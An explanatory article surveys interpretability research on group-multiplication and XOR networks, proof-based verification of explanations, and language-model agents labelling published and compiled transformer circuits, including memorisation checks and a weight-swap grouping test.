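A permutation of five objects rearranges them among five places. There are 120 such permutations, and doing one after another always gives one of the 120. For example, if the first moves the object in place 5 to place 2, and the second moves the object in place 2 to place 1, the combined permutation moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The 120 permutations form a group, called S5, because combining them is also associative, one of them leaves every object in place, and each has an inverse that undoes it.

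The networks take two shuffles, x and y, and score each of the 120 candidates z for the combined shuffle xy, which means "first y, then x". They have one hidden layer of neurons, and the score is

score(z) = bias(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y))

Each neuron adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the sum is positive, the neuron changes the candidates' scores. The two teams disagreed about what these numbers mean.

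### The matrix account

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the networks multiply matrices. A representation of a group gives each element a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. An irreducible representation is one that doesn't split into smaller ones.

Adding hours on a twelve-hour clock is a simpler group that shows the idea. The matrix for k hours rotates the plane by 30k degrees. To add 2 and 3, the algorithm would:

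1. Look up the matrices for 2 and 3, which rotate by 60° and 90°.
2. Multiply them, which gives a rotation by 150°.
3. For each candidate, undo its rotation and take the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the result. The trace is 2 for the right answer, 5, because no rotation is left. It is 1.73 for 6 and −2 for 11.

The S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely used two irreducible representations. One is the sign, which is 1 for a shuffle made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. The other, the standard representation, consists of 4 × 4 matrices. The traces of these two explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing the part of the neurons' activations that matched the standard matrix of the product raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, worse than random guessing (4.79). But that part accounted for only 11.3% of the variance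 of the neurons concerned. The researchers did not fully explain how adding two numbers and applying ReLU could multiply 4 × 4 matrices.

### The coset account

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the same set-up and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the one-number sign. They concluded that the networks use cosets. The 24 shuffles that don't move the object in place 5 form a subgroup, because combining any two of them gives another of the 24. Following each of them with the same shuffle gives a coset, such as the 24 shuffles that move the object in place 5 to place 1.

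One of their example neurons detects whether the combined shuffle belongs to this coset. Its inputs depend on the place k where the object lands in between:

| Place k | r(y), if y moves the object from 5 to k | l(x), if x moves the object from k to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

If y moves the object to place 2 and x moves the object in place 2 to place 1, the inputs cancel (−2 + 2 = 0). If x instead leaves the object in place 1 where it is, the sum is −2 + 4 = 2, so the neuron fires and raises the scores of candidates outside the coset relative to those inside. If x moves the object in place 4 to place 1, the sum is −4, but ReLU turns this into zero, as if the inputs had cancelled. A second neuron with the signs reversed fires in such cases. Knowing which of the 25 combinations of starting and final place apply is enough to identify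 the shuffle.

Stander and colleagues trained networks on permutations of five or six objects and found that over 99% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall. In 126 of 128 networks trained on permutations of five objects (S5), removing the other neurons had no effect on accuracy.

The network's scores can't show which of the two accounts is correct, because both predict higher scores for candidates that put more objects in the right place. The trace of the standard matrix equals the number of objects the candidate puts in the right place, minus one. The number of cosets that contain both the candidate and the right answer also equals the number of objects in the right place, without subtracting one.

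### Interventions that a different algorithm also passes

Stander and colleagues tested the coset account by changing the networks and checking for the effects it predicts. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the tests on networks trained to add modulo 53. (This Wu is not the one who replied to Makelov and colleagues.) Since 53 is prime, the group has only trivial subgroups, so these networks can't be using the coset algorithm.

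| Change to the network | Accuracy, S5 | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

Stander and colleagues emphasized the last change because it also reduced the loss, which the matrix account doesn't predict. But it reduced the loss on addition modulo 53 too, from 0.0711 to 0.0045. Wu and colleagues explain this with the identity ReLU(s) = (s + |s|)/2. The s/2 parts cancel across neurons, so replacing ReLU(s) with |s| just doubles the useful part. The lower loss is therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although a different result could have refuted it.

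### How the neurons combine

Wu and colleagues found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how they work together. The neuron in the example above can be rewritten using the labels 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for places 1 to 5. The neuron takes the label of the place x moves the object from and subtracts the label of the place y moved it to.

On Wu and colleagues' account, there is a neuron like this for every starting place j and final place i, and all 25 use the same five labels. The output weights follow a fixed pattern too. Up to scale, they are −0.8 for candidates that move the object in j to i and 0.2 for all others. With the labels above, adding up the 25 neurons gives

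score(z) = 8 − Σₖ ReLU(a_p(k) − aₖ)

where aₖ is the label of place k and p = x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is what remains of the candidate after undoing x and y. For the right answer, p moves nothing, so every term in the sum is zero and the score is 8. If p swaps places 1 and 2, the candidate loses 2 points and scores 6. If p swaps places 1 and 5, it loses 8 and scores 0. No wrong candidate loses less than 2, so the right answer leads by 2 points for all 14,400 pairs of inputs.

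This account also relates matrices to cosets. The standard representation permutes five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, and the shuffles that leave a given vector in place form a subgroup. The labels are the positions of these vectors along one shared direction. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights have both the property Chughtai and colleagues found and the one Stander and colleagues found exactly when they have this form.

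The coset account allows networks that would work badly. It requires a neuron's inputs to cancel for the right pairs, but doesn't require their sum to be far from zero for the others. If places 1 and 2 had labels 4 and 3.999, the cancellation would still be perfect, but a candidate that confused the two places would lose only 0.001 points. The account also specifies the output weights only loosely and omits the bias.

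Wu and colleagues can also explain why the networks learn the standard representation more often than another one with matrices of the same size, a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest suitable set of vectors has 5 members for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so a full set of pairs takes 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other.

### A proof of accuracy as a test

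If researchers understand how a network works, they should be able to check its accuracy without trying every input. Wu and colleagues turned this idea into a test. They wrote a program, called a verifier, that takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is false. The verifier works in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
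2. Calculate the smallest lead the right answer can have in the idealised network.
3. Use the differences between the two networks to calculate how much of that lead the real network could lose.
4. Count the input pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible loss.

In the example, the lead is 2. If the real network could reduce that lead by at most 1.5 on some pair, its answer to that pair is certainly right. If it could reduce the lead by 2.5, the pair doesn't count, although the answer may still be right.

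Trying every input gives the exact accuracy without any explanation, so the verifier's speed matters. On Wu and colleagues' account, the lead is the same for every pair, so step 2 needs only one run of the idealised network. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. Nearly all the bounds were close to either 100% or 0%, and the average was 50.4%. The verifier for the coset account returned 0% every time, even for networks trained without the bias that the account ignores. The matrix account gave no useful bound either, but this is a weaker result because Wu and colleagues describe verifiers only for the coset account and their own, and the matrix account leaves too much of the ReLU step unspecified to build an idealised network.

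A failed bound doesn't refute an explanation. The coset verifier uses worst-case assumptions about everything the explanation leaves unspecified, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. The networks were almost perfectly accurate, so a bound of 0% reflects a gap in the proof.

When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks for which their own account gave poor bounds, they found that many didn't fit it. Of the 100 networks, 45 either used different labels in different neurons or lacked neurons for some of the pairs. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7%. All 100 had the properties that the two earlier teams described, so those properties alone could not have distinguished the two groups.

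A good bound is strong evidence for the formula in an explanation. Like a faithfulness score, though, it doesn't depend on the words an analyst uses to describe the neurons.

Later theory supports part of the unified account. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, proved that training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation, and that the neuron's weights there take a simple (rank-one) form. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) notes that this form is essentially Wu and colleagues' main claim. The proof covers networks that square their inputs instead of applying ReLU, and it doesn't establish that the neurons share their labels. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still describes these networks in terms of representations, and adds that the representations vary with the random starting weights.

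### Many readings of one XOR network

In the group networks, a stricter test favoured one account. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues studied networks that compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Far more explanations passed their tests.

More than one labelling can fit the same network. For example, suppose a network takes inputs A and B, has two hidden neurons h₁ = A + B and h₂ = ReLU(2A + 2B − 1), and outputs 3h₁ − 2h₂.

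| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

One analyst counts h₁ as "on" when it is at least 1 and h₂ as "on" only at 3. Then h₁ is OR, h₂ is AND, and the output is "OR but not AND", which is XOR. Another analyst counts h₁ as "on" only at 2 and h₂ as "on" when it is at least 1. Now h₁ is AND and h₂ is OR, and "OR but not AND" still gives the right output for all four inputs.

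An interchange test can separate these two labellings. The test runs the network on 0 and 1 but gives h₁ its value from the run on 1 and 1. The output is 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4, which counts as 1 if the threshold is 0.5. The first labelling correctly predicts a 1, because OR is on in both runs. The second labelling fails because it predicts a 0, since AND has switched on.

Méloux and colleagues asked whether tests like these leave only one explanation for a trained network. They call two explanations incompatible if both have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way but differ in the algorithm or in where they place its steps in the network.

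Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is small enough to search thoroughly. They searched in two directions:

- **From circuits to algorithms.** They ran every possible circuit on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to assign a logic gate to each neuron that were consistent with its activations and with the gates feeding into it. There were 535.8 such interpretations per circuit on average, and 45,543 in total.
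- **From algorithms to places in the network.** They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings with perfect scores on interchange tests, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations in the first search rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings in the second rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four functions.

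These counts probably overstate the disagreement. If one layer computes OR and the next only passes it on, an explanation that places OR in the first layer counts as incompatible with one that places it in the second, though few researchers would call either wrong. Cases where two different algorithms both get perfect scores are harder to dismiss.

### Replies to the non-uniqueness argument

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether uniqueness matters. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the network, and several explanations can do that equally well. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The comparison works only if the explanations agree on everything that matters. In the invented XOR network, both labellings predicted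 the output for every input, but only one predicted the effect of the patch.

Another reply is to require that an explanation also predict the effect of removing single components. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) considers a network with two parallel pathways, each sufficient for the behaviour. A circuit with either pathway alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly, so there seem to be two rival explanations. The added requirement resolves this case, because an explanation that includes only the first pathway wrongly predicts that removing that pathway will stop the behaviour.

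Researchers can also restrict how an algorithm's variables may be matched to a network's activations. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that without restrictions, a network can count as implementing practically any algorithm. Researchers often allow only linear mappings, such as rotations of the activations. Geiger and colleagues don't think one rule will suit every purpose, and suggest judging mappings by how well they support generalisation and prediction. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a different algorithm.

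Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, accept the non-uniqueness result and ask the easier question of whether two networks share an interpretation, whatever it is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They estimate this by comparing the networks' internal activations. They tested the method on networks hand-built to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the networks' algorithms sorted the list and two counted. Similarity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method could show that two descriptions belong to the same family, but it doesn't identify any component's role.

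Non-uniqueness might also be peculiar to tiny networks, and the evidence from larger ones is less direct. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran circuit discovery on the IOI task in GPT-2 small with thousands of combinations of published settings, and converted each circuit into a standard statement about which layers matter most and how large the circuit is. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common one attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common to late layers. When circuit size was held fixed and left out of the statement, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. The circuits' functional agreement was close to chance (a kappa of 0.015), so they did not appear to be interchangeable versions of one mechanism. But the statements concern location and size, not roles, and the circuits came from different settings. The study shows that the choice of method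 matters in a real language model, but not that thousands of role labels would pass the same strict test.

### When a role can be wrong

A role label is wrong in a useful sense only if it fails a test that a rival label passes. Swapping the name-mover and S-inhibition labels in the IOI circuit is wrong by this standard, because the layer order and the patching results both rule out the swapped labels.

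The group networks are less clear-cut. The same neuron can have input weights that are constant on cosets and weights that come from one irreducible representation, so a scorer who used one description as the reference label should not mark the other wrong. The mistake was to treat either property as a complete account of the algorithm. Stander and colleagues' objection that the networks don't multiply matrices also depends on what counts as multiplying. The neurons never produce the product matrix as a separate quantity, but together they give each candidate answer a score that depends on it.

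The tests that Méloux and colleagues used on the XOR networks can't show that any of the surviving labels is wrong. If a benchmark used one of the 45,543 interpretations as its reference, a method that found a different one would get a low role score even though its interpretation passed the same tests. When a network is built with known roles, the builder's labels record what each part was meant to do, but another labelling might also pass every test.

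## Language-model agents labelling published circuits

Describing components' roles by hand is slow. Wang and colleagues designed a separate experiment for nearly every class of head in the IOI circuit. Haklay and colleagues instead gave a language model the components of each of six published circuits and prompted it to describe what every component did. Because the model received the right components, every error in its answers was about roles.

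| Task | Model | Components | Published groups | Share in the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 | 22% |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | 29% |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 | 67% |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 | 50% |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 | 41% |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 | 63% |

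In the acronym task, the model must complete "CE" with "O" after "The Chief Executive Officer". In entity tracking, the prompt gives the locations of several objects ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q"), and the model must predict what one of the boxes contains.

The last column gives the accuracy of a labeller that assigns every component the most common label. For entity tracking, labelling every component a "value fetcher" would be right 63% of the time. Greater-Than is easier still, because one published group contains all the MLP layers and the other contains all the heads. Anyone who knows which components are heads can reproduce the grouping without running an experiment.

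### The agent and its tools

The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1, a model that Anthropic released in 2025. It studies one component at a time, at the token position where the component acts in the published circuit. It starts with 20 task prompts and can call four tools:

- **Attention patterns** show which tokens a head attends to.
- **The logit lens** converts a component's output directly into next-token probabilities, as if it were the final state of the residual stream.
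- **Activation patching** reports how the model's next-token probabilities change. The agent can write the second prompt itself.
- **Token positions** list the tokens in a prompt with their numbers, so that the agent can aim the other tools correctly.

In each round, the agent analyses the latest results, proposes several hypotheses, and designs experiments to choose between them. It stops when it is ready to give a final description, after an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

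In one run, the agent studied head 9.9, a name mover in the IOI circuit. On the initial prompts, the head gave more than 80% of its attention to the person who wasn't giving, and the logit lens often gave that person's name a probability above 0.9. The agent proposed five explanations. For example, the head might look for the recipient of a gift, the person who isn't acting, or just the first name in the sentence. The agent then tried other verbs ("Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to"), reversed the order of the names, added a third person, and patched the head. It concluded that the head finds the human recipient of an action and promotes that person's name.

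The agent's description agrees with the published label on the main point, but some of the detail is doubtful. The agent described the head as specialised for human names, but the same head copies capital letters in the acronym circuit, which is also in GPT-2 small. The agent also reported that patching the head doesn't transfer specific names, which is hard to reconcile with the copy score of over 95% that Wang and colleagues measured.

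The tools work better for name movers than for S-inhibition heads. A name mover's attention and direct output reveal most of its role. An S-inhibition head works by changing where other heads attend, but the patching tool reports only the model's output probabilities. The agent can find that such a head attends to the repeated name and affects the answer, but it can't measure how the head changes the name movers' attention, which Wang and colleagues measured to confirm the role. If the agent still labels the head correctly, it must have inferred or remembered part of the label.

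After the agent has described every component, Claude groups those with similar functions and describes each group. It works from the written descriptions and the evidence they cite, without running further experiments.

For comparison, Haklay and colleagues also built a one-shot system. It runs all the tools on ten prompts with randomly chosen patching prompts, then gives Claude the results and asks for a description in a single pass, with no chance to follow up.

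### Three scores

The judge is OpenAI's GPT-5. It receives one of Claude's descriptions and all the published descriptions for that circuit, and picks the published one that matches best. It may pick the same published description for more than one of Claude's.

**Component functionality accuracy** is the share of components whose individual descriptions the judge matches to the right published group.

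**Cluster functionality accuracy** does the same for the descriptions of Claude's groups. The judge assigns each group a published label, and every component in the group inherits it. With m groups K₁ to Kₘ,

accuracy = (1/m) Σⱼ (correctly labelled components in Kⱼ / all components in Kⱼ)

Small groups therefore count as much as large ones. If Claude forms a group of nine heads with the right description and a group of one head with the wrong description, the score is (1 + 0)/2 = 50%, although nine of the ten heads have the right description.

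**Component assignment accuracy** is the share of components whose groups match under the best one-to-one pairing of Claude's groups with the published ones. It ignores the descriptions and doesn't use the judge. In the IOI example, the exchanged labels would score 100% on this measure, but 61% and 67% on the other two if the judge made no mistakes.

The setup also reveals part of the grouping, because Claude groups the components at each token position separately. In the IOI circuit, the duplicate-token and induction heads act at the subject's second mention, the previous-token heads act just after its first mention, and the remaining nine heads act at the end of the sentence. A system that put all the heads at each position into one group would, under the best pairing, match four induction heads, two previous-token heads and four S-inhibition heads, or 10 of 18 (56%).

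### Agent and one-shot system compared

Haklay and colleagues ran the component analysis three times for each task and the grouping five times for each analysis, then averaged the results. Both systems scored fairly well, but their results usually did not fully match the published explanations. The agent was not consistently better than the one-shot system, even though it could test its own hypotheses.

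The run on head 9.9 suggests one reason. The attention patterns and logit lens results that the agent received at the start were already enough to pick "name mover" from six labels. Later rounds added detail, some of it doubtful, but the judge only has to find the closest label, so a more careful description doesn't raise the score and a mistaken detail may not lower it.

The scores also don't measure how a system reached its answer. Haklay and colleagues consider the agent's tests on new kinds of prompts an advantage over the one-shot system, but their evaluation gives no credit for them. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) scores the research process instead. Its automated evaluator checks whether the experiments are coherent, the results can be reproduced, and the findings generalise. It agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and found 51 problems that human reviewers had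 missed. This approach could catch an unsupported label even if the label matched the published one.

### Doubtful reference labels

The agent sometimes disagreed with a published label and may have been right. Tigges and colleagues labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M, part of the IOI circuit, a "previous-token" head. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show the head attending to the previous token, so Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 passages from the Pile, a large collection of text. The head gave the previous token the most attention in only 42% of cases.

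The label may still be partly right, because a head with no preference for the previous token would be unlikely to choose it that often in a long passage. The two teams also used different measures: the previous-token score that Tigges and colleagues describe averages the attention weight on the preceding token, whereas the 42% is how often that token received the most attention. And a role in the IOI circuit is a claim only about IOI sentences. A fairer label might be "often attends to the previous token", but a score that allows one right answer per head can't reflect that qualification.

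Some of the labels for Pythia-160M also overlap. Head 9.1 is labelled a "negative name mover" and head 9.5 a "negative copy suppression head", but according to the reference descriptions, both lower the score of names they attend to. McDougall and colleagues had already reinterpreted GPT-2 small's negative name movers as copy suppressors. An agent could therefore describe head 9.5 correctly and still lose the point because the judge chose the label for 9.1. The evidence for the copy suppression label may also be weak. Tigges and colleagues required a score above only 10% on McDougall and colleagues' ablation measure, on which head 10.7 in GPT-2 small scores 76.9%. They acknowledge that such thresholds can be arbitrary, and used them mainly to apply one standard throughout training.

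The entity-tracking labels are doubtful on a larger scale. The published study classified 40 heads as value fetchers, which attend to the object in the right box and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 prompts. The table shows four of them:

| Head | Attends most to the right object | Output favours a wrong object | Patching raises the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
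| 15.5 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| 18.3 | 89% | 2% | 4% |
| 24.5 | 17% | 66% | 18% |
| 14.13 | 2% | 0% | 11% |

The last column gives the number of prompts on which replacing the head's value raised the probability of the right object by at least 1%, which would suggest that the head had been lowering that probability. Heads 15.5 and 18.3 attend to the right object, as the label implies. Head 24.5 usually promotes a wrong object, and head 14.13 almost never attends most to the right one.

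Only 12 of the 40 heads attend most to the right object in more than half of the prompts, and five attend most to a wrong object in more than half. The patching results are weaker evidence against the label, since no head exceeds 18%. The heads may fetch the right value as a group even if many do so unreliably on their own, in which case the label describes the group better than its members. Most of the reference labels for this task are value fetchers, so an agent that described individual heads more accurately than the original study could lose a large part of its score.

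*S^3martCirc* (2026) argues more generally that current interpretation methods depend heavily on subjective human judgment, and that roles such as "name mover" are tied too closely to one task. It proposes two broad, measurable categories of role instead. These would make disagreements like the one over head 2.6 rarer, but would also give heads with different functions the same label.

### Memorised answers

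Claude might have matched published labels because it had read them. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the IOI circuit from memory, without experiments or web access. It gave the published role for all 16 duplicate-token, previous-token, induction, S-inhibition and name-mover heads, but wrongly listed heads 1.4 and 2.2 as duplicate-token heads too. Claude could therefore have got nearly all the right answers for this task from memory alone.

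The problem was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the original terms, although the one-shot system once called head 9.9 a name mover. Both systems also made mistakes on IOI despite having memorised the answers.

The judge, GPT-5, also recalled the circuit, but less accurately, giving some real components wrong or partly wrong roles. It labelled heads 0.1 and 0.10 as previous-token heads, but they are duplicate-token heads. It stated that head 10.7 lowers the subject's score, but in IOI sentences the head mostly lowers the right name's score. It also described S-inhibition heads as directly lowering the subject's score, as well as influencing the name movers. These errors may not have affected its grading, because it was given the published descriptions, but they are a reason to check its decisions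 by hand.

A model can guess the roles in a circuit it doesn't remember. When asked about entity tracking, Claude said it didn't know the published circuit, then suggested that early heads link each object to its box, middle heads store the link, and late heads look up the box in the question and copy the object. This is broadly similar to the published account. Researchers have studied only a few kinds of circuit closely, so a model trained on this literature can make a plausible guess from the task alone.

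### Adding noise to the evidence

To find out whether Claude used the experimental results or its memory, Haklay and colleagues gave both systems increasingly unreliable evidence on the IOI task. They shuffled the numbers in each tool's output and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

noisy result = (1 − α) · original + α · shuffled

The evidence is intact at α = 0 and all noise at α = 1. If Claude were reciting the published answer, its accuracy should stay about the same at every α. Accuracy stayed nearly the same up to α = 0.7, then fell substantially for both systems.

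The fall shows that the evidence mattered. The flat part is harder to interpret, because the true pattern can still be detectable under a lot of noise. Suppose a head gives "Mary" 0.8 of its attention and four other words 0.05 each, and the shuffle moves the 0.8 to "store". At α = 0.7, "Mary" gets 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275 and "store" gets 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.575. On this prompt alone, the head seems to attend to "store". But if the shuffle differs between prompts, the false peak moves while the indirect object keeps getting extra attention. A system that compares ten prompts could still find the pattern without remembering anything.

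The fall also doesn't show that Claude would have done as well without its memory. The agent's instructions are to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it may have set aside remembered answers that the evidence contradicted. When the evidence was good, memory could still have helped it choose between two plausible descriptions. Haklay and colleagues conclude only that memorisation can't fully explain the results.

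All these results are for Claude Opus 4.1 as the labeller and GPT-5 as the judge, and stronger models have appeared since. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 in a 2026 study of agents that predict whether a specific change to a prompt will alter a model's behaviour. The researchers could check each prediction by making the change, so they needed no published explanation as a reference, and they found that interpretability tools didn't improve the predictions. Newer models would probably design better experiments on the six circuits, but Haklay and colleagues printed the reference labels for all six, so models trained later may have memorised them. Using circuits with roles known in advance, such as the 84 in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), can avoid this dependence on published answers.

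### The weight-swap test

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs neither reference labels nor a judge. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's behaviour. They exchange the QK weights of two heads, which determine where the heads attend, and in a separate run the OV weights, which determine what they write. After each exchange, they measure how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved:

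distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_QK + √JSD_OV)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original and the new probabilities, which is zero if they are identical. If the QK exchange gives a JSD of 0.04 and the OV exchange gives 0.16, the distance is ½ (√0.04 + √0.16) = ½ (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3. Haklay and colleagues used 40 prompts per task and measured every pair of heads in each circuit.

They then scored each grouping with the silhouette, a standard measure of how well groups are separated. For one head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its silhouette is

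s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score for the grouping is the average over all heads. It is close to 1 if heads are much closer to their own group than to any other, and negative if they tend to be closer to another group.

Suppose A and B are name movers, C and D are S-inhibition heads, and A's distances are 0.1 to B, 0.4 to C and 0.5 to D. With the published groups, A's mean distance is a = 0.1 to the rest of its own group and b = (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.45 to the other group, so its silhouette is (0.45 − 0.1)/0.45 = 0.78. If a system groups A with C and B with D, then a = 0.4 and b = (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3, and A's silhouette falls to (0.3 − 0.4)/0.4 = −0.25.

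| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean (best) | One-shot, mean (best) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) | 0.739 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) | 0.034 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) | 0.506 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) | 0.318 |
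| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) | 0.378 |

Greater-Than is missing, presumably because the test covers only attention heads and all the heads in that circuit belong to one group.

The published groups beat random ones on every task, so the test picks up some of the structure that researchers found. But the best published score, 0.21, is far from 1. On the coloured objects task, the published groups score almost zero and no better than the systems' average. On the acronym task, the best groupings from both systems score nearly twice as high as the published one. Either these groupings are better or the test is too noisy to rank groupings of only eight heads.

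The last column gives Kendall's rank correlation between the silhouette and component assignment accuracy. This is the share of pairs of groupings that the two measures put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the correlation is 0.739, which means that, ignoring ties, the measures agree on about 87% of pairs. A researcher with several runs and no reference labels could therefore use the silhouette to pick a good one. On IOI in Pythia-160M, the correlation is 0.034 (p = 0.81), which means agreement on about 52% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

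The Pythia groups may be part of the reason. Four of the seven contain a single head, so *a* can't be calculated for those heads. They usually get a silhouette of 0, so the score for the published grouping depends on the other ten heads. The doubtful reference labels could also lower the correlation, since a grouping with a high silhouette can still differ from an incorrect reference.

### What a small swap distance means

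Exchanging whole heads within a layer would be useless as a test, because a layer adds up the outputs of its heads and their order doesn't matter. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) proves this for a more general kind of reordering. Any two heads in the same layer would have a distance of zero, whatever they did. Exchanging the QK and OV weights separately avoids this problem.

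It doesn't remove the problem entirely. Two heads in the same layer with attention patterns A₁ and A₂ together write A₁·OV₁ + A₂·OV₂. Exchanging either their QK weights or their OV weights gives A₂·OV₁ + A₁·OV₂ (ignoring bias terms), so both halves of the distance measure the same change. If the two attention patterns are identical, the exchange changes nothing and the distance is zero, even if one head raises the score of "Mary" and the other lowers it.

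Name mover 10.0 and negative name mover 10.7 come close to this case because they share a layer and both attend to the indirect object. Their patterns must differ enough to separate them, though, since Haklay and colleagues found that the other two name movers were closer to head 10.0 than heads from other groups were. Still, a small distance between two heads in one layer could mean that they attend to the same words rather than that they do the same thing.

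The type of swap also matters for whole layers. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) compared replacing one layer's weights with another's, which removes one layer's computation, and exchanging the two layers, which keeps both but changes their order. On average, exchanging neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 8B changed the output only 0.30 times as much as replacing one with the other. Garcia argues that an exchange tests whether order matters and a replacement tests whether one layer can do the other's job. The weight-swap test is also an exchange, although it splits the heads and exchanges their parts. A replacement test would therefore be a useful check on heads that seem interchangeable.

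The distance also depends on how much the heads affect the output and which layers they are in. Two weak heads with unrelated roles can look similar because swapping their weights barely changes the output. Heads that share a role can look dissimilar if they are in different layers, because each head's weights were trained on the inputs to its own layer. The duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small, for example, are in layers 0 and 3.

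None of these calculations uses the descriptions. The distances come from the weights and the model's outputs, and the silhouette adds only the grouping of heads. A system that exchanged the labels "name mover" and "S-inhibition" but kept the published IOI groups would still score 0.21, the same as the correct labelling. The weight-swap test can support a claim that two heads share a role, but identifying that role requires a separate test.

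## Language-model agents labelling circuits with known roles

Training a network to implement an algorithm chosen in advance can avoid the doubtful labels and memorised answers that Haklay and colleagues found. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues wrote reference labels for the 163 circuit components of 84 small transformers trained this way. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, gives an agent the circuit, then scores the roles the agent assigns to the components and its description of the whole network's task.

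### From a program to a trained component

The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation that treats each position separately corresponds to an MLP layer, and one that gathers values from several positions corresponds to an attention head. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns such programs directly into weights. Their main example computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It takes two steps:

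1. An MLP layer computes a variable called is_x, which is 1 if the token is "x" and 0 otherwise.
2. An attention head averages is_x over all positions up to and including the current one.

For the input c, x, a, the values of is_x are 0, 1, 0. The network outputs their running averages, which are 0/1, 1/2 and 1/3.

The roles in a compiled network are certain, but the network is very unlike a trained one. Most of its weights are zero, and every variable has its own part of the residual stream. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore used compiled networks as templates for training more realistic ones. They matched each head or MLP layer in the template with a component in the same layer of the new network, and trained the new network to meet three goals:

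- It gives the right output when nothing is changed.
- If a matched component's output is replaced with its output on another input, the new network and the template still agree.
- If the same is done to a component outside the circuit, the answer stays the same.

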